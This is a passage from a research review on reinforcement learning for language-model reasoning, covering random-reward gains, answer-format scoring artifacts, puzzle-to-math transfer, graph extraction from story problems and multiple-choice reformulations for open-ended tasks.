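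This result explains how Yue and colleagues could find no new abilities in mathematics while others found them on less familiar problems. Zhang and colleagues cite several of these replies to Yue and colleagues, including one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to combine functions in ways that the original model could not. Kabra and colleagues' models improved on tasks set in invented worlds that they could not have memorised. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum.

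Another experiment tested whether skill carries over from one story setting to another. In pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. They then trained on both settings equally during RL. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the skill did not transfer to it. If it made up 1%, the models could solve even its 20-operation problems after RL.

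The models had therefore not learned a method that works on the same graph in any wording. But a model trained only on zoo stories may never have seen the word "teacher", whereas an ordinary language model has seen almost every common word many times. The 1% threshold may not apply to larger models trained on web text.

### Gains from random rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a model can improve even when its rewards have nothing to do with the right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. These are the gains that Shao and colleagues reported:

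| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

They argue that this happens because GRPO's "clip" function reinforces what the model already tends to do. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 0.9. Random rewards can push the probability up to 1 without reaching the upper limit of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, but the downward push stops at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

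One such habit for this model was writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of replies containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Others suspect that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

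But memorised test questions cannot be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic with OLMo-2-7B. It compares a version of the model from the end of main pretraining with one from early in *mid-training*, a later stage that uses more selective and task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same replies with the same random rewards. When the replies came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

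Results with random rewards varied so much between runs that a single run could be very misleading. The later version gained only 4.5 points on average when the replies came from the earlier version, but the best of its 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%.

The two versions in that test started with different scores, but models that start with the same score can still learn very different amounts. In another test, two versions of OLMo both started at 3.5%. When trained with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training may also be why Qwen models respond to RL so much better than Llama models. They cite work in which Llama models caught up after mid-training on structured reasoning.

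Some studies train Qwen on graphs or puzzles and then report higher mathematics scores. If random rewards can produce most of the gain on a benchmark, a higher score doesn't show that the model learned anything from those tasks. Researchers can check for this by repeating the training with random rewards, or with a format-only reward like the one Kabra and colleagues used.

Stojanovski and colleagues reported no such control in their transfer experiments. A control matters most for results like theirs on MATH, where Qwen gained a lot and Llama almost nothing. This concern is weaker for the RACES comparison, because the copy trained on single tasks also had RL with correct rewards, so any general benefit of RL should have helped both copies.

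### The same answer in a different place

A model's score can also rise because the scoring program finds more of its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models that improved on multiple-choice questions about other subjects after RL on mathematics. On one question, the original Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RL model put B in a box, the format commonly used for mathematical answers. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks the first one wrong.

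When such a program scored replies to 500 science questions, RL appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu rescored the same replies with a program that could find the answer in either place, and the gain was 9.8 points. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from a change of format. That share was still 79% when the prompt asked for the answer in a box.

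A 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method showed almost no such effect, so the 82% does not apply to every model. The figure also comes from scoring programs that Lyu chose, not from the developers' published results. But Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results. They argue in an essay that some of the papers had underrated the original model.

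He and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier evaluation. They raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's BBH score from 62.7% to 70.4% without training it, by telling it where to put its answers and accepting more ways of writing them. Rescoring saved replies takes much less compute than another RL run, but it detects only differences in format. A random-reward run is still needed to find out whether RL merely strengthened a behavior the model already had.

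### From puzzles to mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tracked the steps in a model's reasoning to see what might carry over from one subject to another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as joining islands with bridges, and tested it on competition mathematics. They first trained it to imitate correct puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then used a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

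| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| SFT, then RL with a bonus for unusual solutions | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

The rise in pass@32 after RL suggests that puzzle practice can do more than make existing solutions more likely. But nearly all the improvement on AIME came from SFT. As with NPG-Muse, the model may simply have learned its teacher's style of long reasoning. The main comparison did not test this or include RL with random rewards.

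The researchers split each solution into short passages and trained a classifier to sort them into nine kinds of step. The kinds include making a plan, calculating, checking a result, trying out a guess (hypothesising) and going back after a mistake (backtracking). These are the average numbers of four kinds in a solution to an OlymMATH-Hard problem:

| Kind of step | After SFT | After RL without the bonus |
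|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Checking | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Hypothesising | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Before SFT, the model wrote an average of 2.8 steps of all kinds, with almost no guesses or backtracking. SFT on puzzles raised the total to 19.6, so the model carried the new kinds of step over to mathematics. RL then produced longer runs of calculating and checking but made the model less likely to change its approach. This fits the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues found in path-finding. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that backtracking stops being worthwhile once the model can usually solve the puzzles directly, although hard mathematics often requires it.

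They therefore added a bonus for correct solutions containing passages the model would have been unlikely to write before RL. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesising partly recovered, and pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard rose from 29% to 36%.

It is less certain that backtracking caused this improvement. The benchmark has 100 problems. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 that the other RL model missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. On those 16 problems, only 3 of the 24 correct solutions contained the guessing and backtracking patterns the researchers were looking for. The share was smaller among wrong solutions (8 of 488), so these patterns may help.

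## Finding the structure in ordinary language and judging open answers

A generated graph problem gives the model its nodes, its edges and a question. People rarely write that way. Suppose a manager at a flour mill sends this note:

The van broke down outside Leeds on Monday, so the flour didn't get to Morton until Tuesday afternoon. The school had no bread at lunch on Tuesday, and Morton has rung to apologise. The van had only just been repainted. How do we stop this happening again?

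A model has to identify the nodes in a text before it can apply any graph skills. For example, in one note, Morton sounds like a town in the first sentence and a person in the second, but the note makes most sense if Morton is a bakery in both. The note also mentions new paint, which doesn't need a node.

Then the model has to find the edges. Nothing in the note says that Morton bakes the school's bread, or that it uses the mill's flour to do so. Without that link, the breakdown and the missing bread are unrelated events. With it, the note becomes a short chain:

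(mill, van), (van, Morton's bakery), (Morton's bakery, school)

The model also has to work out what the manager is asking. One reading is a standard graph problem, finding every point whose failure would cut the school off from the mill, and the answer would be the van and the bakery. But the most useful reply may be that Morton should keep a spare sack of flour. The graph doesn't include a spare sack, and no program can mark that reply as right or wrong.

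Training on edge lists gives a model no practice at finding the structure in ordinary language or judging open answers. Even NLGift's friendship stories name both ends of every edge, and the invented articles that Kabra and colleagues used state each relation explicitly.

### The same problem as a story

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) measures how much difficulty the wording adds by posing identical problems in textbook and everyday language. In the textbook version of graph colouring, for example, the model must colour nodes with as few colours as possible so that joined nodes get different colours. In an everyday version, the model plans birthday parties so that no two people who used to be a couple attend the same one.

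One test had OpenAI's GPT-4o reason through the problem in text, and the other had it write a program that passed the problem to an exact solver. The table shows the share of problems it solved optimally. The knapsack problem asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

| Problem | Reasoning, textbook | Reasoning, story | Program, textbook | Program, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
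| Graph colouring | 60.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Knapsack | 48.0% | 46.2% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| Travelling salesman | 31.3% | 29.6% | 86.0% | 48.9% |

The story wording hurt GPT-4o's results much more when it wrote programs for a solver. The solver does the same calculation for the story and textbook versions, so the extra errors must come from turning the story into a formal problem. But Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-32B wrote better programs for the graph-colouring stories than for the textbook versions, though their starting scores were very low.

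Changing the question lowered accuracy even more. Duchnowski and colleagues used a version of graph colouring in which nodes that are *not* joined must have different colours. They also removed every edge and joined every pair of nodes that had been unjoined, so the same colourings were still correct. GPT-4o's accuracy when reasoning in text fell from 60.7% to 1.3%, probably because it kept solving the familiar version.

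The study's two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, were not consistently less accurate on stories, although their accuracy fell by more than 20 points in some cases.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, found losses in stronger models with harder problems. They rewrote competition mathematics as stories about things like energy systems and drones. In a further version they hid some of the conditions. Instead of saying that there are 25 indicator lights, for example, the problem might say that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs. These are the scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2025:

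| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |

Across 61 models, plain stories lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points. The hidden conditions lowered it by 20 points for commercial models and 34 for open ones, but they also add calculations, so reading difficulty doesn't explain all of this larger drop. Some models may also have seen the original problems in training, which would make any rewritten version seem harder than it is.

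Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models had set up the right mathematical problem. GPT-5 did so 81.4% of the time, and when it did, it solved the problem correctly 82.7% of the time, so it had trouble with both steps. GPT-5 is over a year old, and the best current models probably make fewer errors.

Fine-tuning on stories improved accuracy on stories but closed only part of the gap. Training a separate model to turn stories into formal problems did not help.

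### Rewarding the right graph

*GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had more success by training one model to both extract and use the graph. The model reads a question, writes out the graph in a fixed format and chooses an algorithm. Software runs the algorithm and returns the result, which the model uses to answer.

The training questions cover six kinds of graph problem, including shortest paths and graph colouring. Each graph appears in eight versions, because the question can be plain or a story, and the nodes can have ordinary labels, random numbers, meaningful names or a messy mixture with several names for one node. In one story, somebody needs the shortest walk to a hospital for a sick sibling. No taxis are available, and the story lists the distances between places with names like Xundral View. The shortest route is 1 + 7 + 8 = 16 km.

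A program fills in templates to make the stories, so it knows the true graph and can score the one the model extracts:

reward = score for the answer + (edges in both graphs)/(edges in either graph)

Suppose the true graph has four edges, and the model gets three right but gives the fourth the wrong length. An edge with the wrong length counts as a different edge, so the two graphs share three of five distinct edges, which scores 0.6. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer with this graph scores 1.6 in total, and a wrong answer with a perfect graph scores 1. A reply in the wrong format gets a penalty instead.

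Yuan and colleagues call this a *structure invariance reward*. It encourages consistency indirectly, because every version of a question has the same true graph, and never compares the model's answers to two wordings. The new names are part of the model's input here, whereas Helff and colleagues renamed the trains only inside the verifier.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B-Base that could all use the graph software:

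| Training | Familiar story settings | New story settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | – |
| SFT | 89.1% | 73.3% |
| SFT, then RL (GRAIN) | 95.8% | 88.0% |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement on familiar settings, but RL made a larger difference on new ones. The size of that difference is uncertain, because an appendix reports only 81.3% for GRAIN on 960 questions with new settings. G1-3B, trained on edge lists, scored 5.9% on the familiar settings, but it had no graph software, and strict marking may also have counted some of its badly formatted answers as wrong.

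The most informative test removed the graph score from the reward. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 84.7%, and the gap between plain questions and stories grew from 1.1 to 11.1 points. Without the graph score, the model extracted the whole graph correctly 63.1% of the time, compared with 97.3% for GRAIN and 90.2% for the model trained with SFT alone. So RL that rewarded only the answer seems to have made the model worse at reading graphs. This is plausible because a missing edge often doesn't affect the answer, for example when it is not on the shortest path.

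Training without varied names also lowered accuracy, to 79.2%. Replacing the RL method with ordinary GRPO made almost no difference, so the reward and the data seem to matter more than the algorithm.

Stories are harder than plain questions for some models and easier for others. In a comparison of shortest-path questions, DeepSeek-3.2 averaged 94.5% on plain questions and 90.7% on stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 32.1% to 61.7%.

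GRAIN trains some of the skills the delivery note requires. The model learns to match several names to one node, ignore irrelevant details and choose an algorithm. But the stories state every edge, so the model gets no practice at inferring unstated ones, such as that Morton bakes the school's bread. Computing the reward also requires the true graph, which is available for generated stories but not for ordinary notes.

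### Does better reasoning help with open questions?

The delivery note has no single correct reply, even for a model that understands it perfectly. In such cases, developers often score replies with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's preferences between replies. It can score almost anything, but it estimates what people would like instead of checking what is true.

In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) asked whether the reasoning that helps with checkable problems also helps with general questions. They had one Qwen3 model write the reasoning and another write the final answer. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of replies that a judge model prefers to an older GPT-4 model's, adjusted for reply length.

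| Reasoning by | Answer by | MATH | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model | 1.7B model | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B model | 1.7B model | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| 1.7B model | 8B model | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| 8B model | 8B model | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, only better reasoning raised the small model's score. On general questions, better reasoning raised it by 10.6 points, and a better answering model raised it by 15.2. Li and colleagues conclude that gains from RLVR do not carry over automatically.

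The title of their paper goes beyond what this experiment shows, because the experiment compares models of different sizes, not the same model before and after RLVR. The comparison between subjects is also uneven. Reasoning about a mathematics problem usually ends with the answer, so the second model only has to copy it, but a model answering a general question still has to write the reply.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on general questions, using GRPO with a reward model, and tested the versions from before and after training with their own and each other's reasoning. The average reward was 0.1842 when the old version did both the reasoning and the answering, and 0.2182 when the new version did both. It was 0.1849 when the old version answered using the new version's reasoning, and 0.2148 when the new version answered using the old version's reasoning. Nearly all the improvement came from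 writing better answers, while the reasoning hardly became more useful, which Li and colleagues call *thinking stagnation*.

The effect was weaker in two other small models, where the new reasoning alone raised the reward by 7% and 11%. The contrast with mathematics is also less sharp than the researchers suggest. After RL on MATH, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 62.6% with only the new reasoning and to 62.5% with only the new answering.

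Their remedy, START, has two stages. The first adjusts the probabilities of the reasoning tokens only, although the reward still depends on the answer. The second is ordinary RL. A judge preferred START's answers to those of ordinary GRPO in 59% of comparisons. The share of replies whose reasoning considered what the user needed rose from 55% to 90%.

START does not separate reasoning from answering as cleanly as intended. After the first stage, the trained model's answering alone raised the reward slightly more than its reasoning alone (0.0055 against 0.0046), even though that stage had not trained on the answer tokens. The same parameters produce both parts of a reply, so training one part also changes the other.

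Reasoning can help in conversation if training rewards the replies it produces. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) trained models to reason before replying to ordinary requests and used a reward model to score the replies. These models scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models given standard reward-model training.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

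Most comparisons between RLVR and reward models change both the prompts and the scoring method, because they use verifiers on mathematics problems and reward models on conversations. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same RL method, each on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or open requests. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the replies.

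| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
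| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier improved conversation, but AlpacaEval scores only reached 30 to 35, whichever prompts the researchers used. More data did not seem to help, since a model that others trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3. When the researchers trained with a reward model instead, scores rose as the prompts became more open.

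Replacing half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts, while keeping the reward model, left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged and raised the AlpacaEval score by 19.7 points. The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave 83.2 on MATH-500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

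Training on chat alone, with no correct answers to compare against, raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Much of the gain usually credited to checkable problems may therefore come from almost any sensible kind of RL, at least for a model that has had no instruction training.

Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so better formatting does not explain the gain. However, none of their eight main runs used random rewards, which have also raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores. Training with the verifier kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems, with a score of 14.3% on AIME compared with 11.7% after training on chat.

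The open-conversation scores depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B as the judge, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the two verifier-trained models scored 8.9 and 11.4. The ranking stayed the same. When the researchers repeated four of the runs with an 8B model, training on chat again gave the highest AlpacaEval score, but the order of the other three runs changed. A judge and a reward model may also share preferences that have little to do with whether a reply is useful.

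### Turning open questions into multiple choice

Another approach is to change the task so that a program can check it. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses existing datasets that pair each request with a preferred and a rejected reply. The model sees both replies in random order and is asked which is better. The program then only has to compare the model's choice, A or B, with the recorded preference.

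They trained on about 20,000 of these questions and tested the models on seven benchmarks of writing, conversation and following instructions. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8, compared with 37.5 after the same amount of training with a reward model. Almost three quarters of the difference came from AlpacaEval and one creative writing test. Direct preference optimization on the same pairs of replies reached only 33.8, so the preference data alone was not enough.

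This method loses several things:

- The model practises judging replies, not writing them. When it trained only on these questions, its replies became very short, so Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of reward-model training to prevent this.
- The "correct" choice is only a recorded preference. If people preferred the more confident of two wrong replies, the verifier rewards the model for agreeing.
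- A guess between two options succeeds half the time, so the reward says little about the reasoning behind any one choice.

The gain also shrank to 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) can make multiple-choice questions from text that has no recorded preferences. GPT-5 finds an important step in a textbook solution, proof or web page, removes it and writes plausible wrong alternatives. The model being trained then chooses what belongs in the gap. In one example, it must pick the correct equation for ammonia reacting with water from a list that also includes similar but incorrect ones.

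They made over 700,000 questions this way and used them to continue training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. The model gave both right and wrong replies to only about a quarter of its old problems, compared with about 70% of the new ones. Training on the old data alone raised its science score by 0.1 points, while adding the new questions raised it by 3.5. Most of the tests were not multiple choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick an option.

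The choice of gaps and alternatives affects what the model practises. When given only three options, the model often found the answer by looking for faults in the other options, without working out the missing step. Nine options made this harder. Some gaps in web pages were easy to fill from the surrounding words, so Lu and colleagues removed questions that the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts. This filter could still miss questions with clues that work only some of the time.

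There is also no independent check that the original text is true or that every alternative is false. The verifier marks only whether the model chose the removed passage. A web page can be wrong, and GPT-5 could write an alternative that fits just as well.

The model could instead write the missing passage itself, without a list of options. Lu and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, using another model to compare each reply with the original passage. On over 83% of the problems, every attempt scored zero, which left GRPO no differences in score to learn from. This happened largely because the model solved the whole problem again instead of filling the gap.

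Masked passages could give a model practice at finding unstated links. If a longer version of the delivery note said that Morton bakes the school's bread, hiding that sentence would make the model look for the connection between the flour and the lunch. But if the model chose from a list of options, the list would include the link and the model would only have to recognise it, whereas the manager's note comes with no such list.
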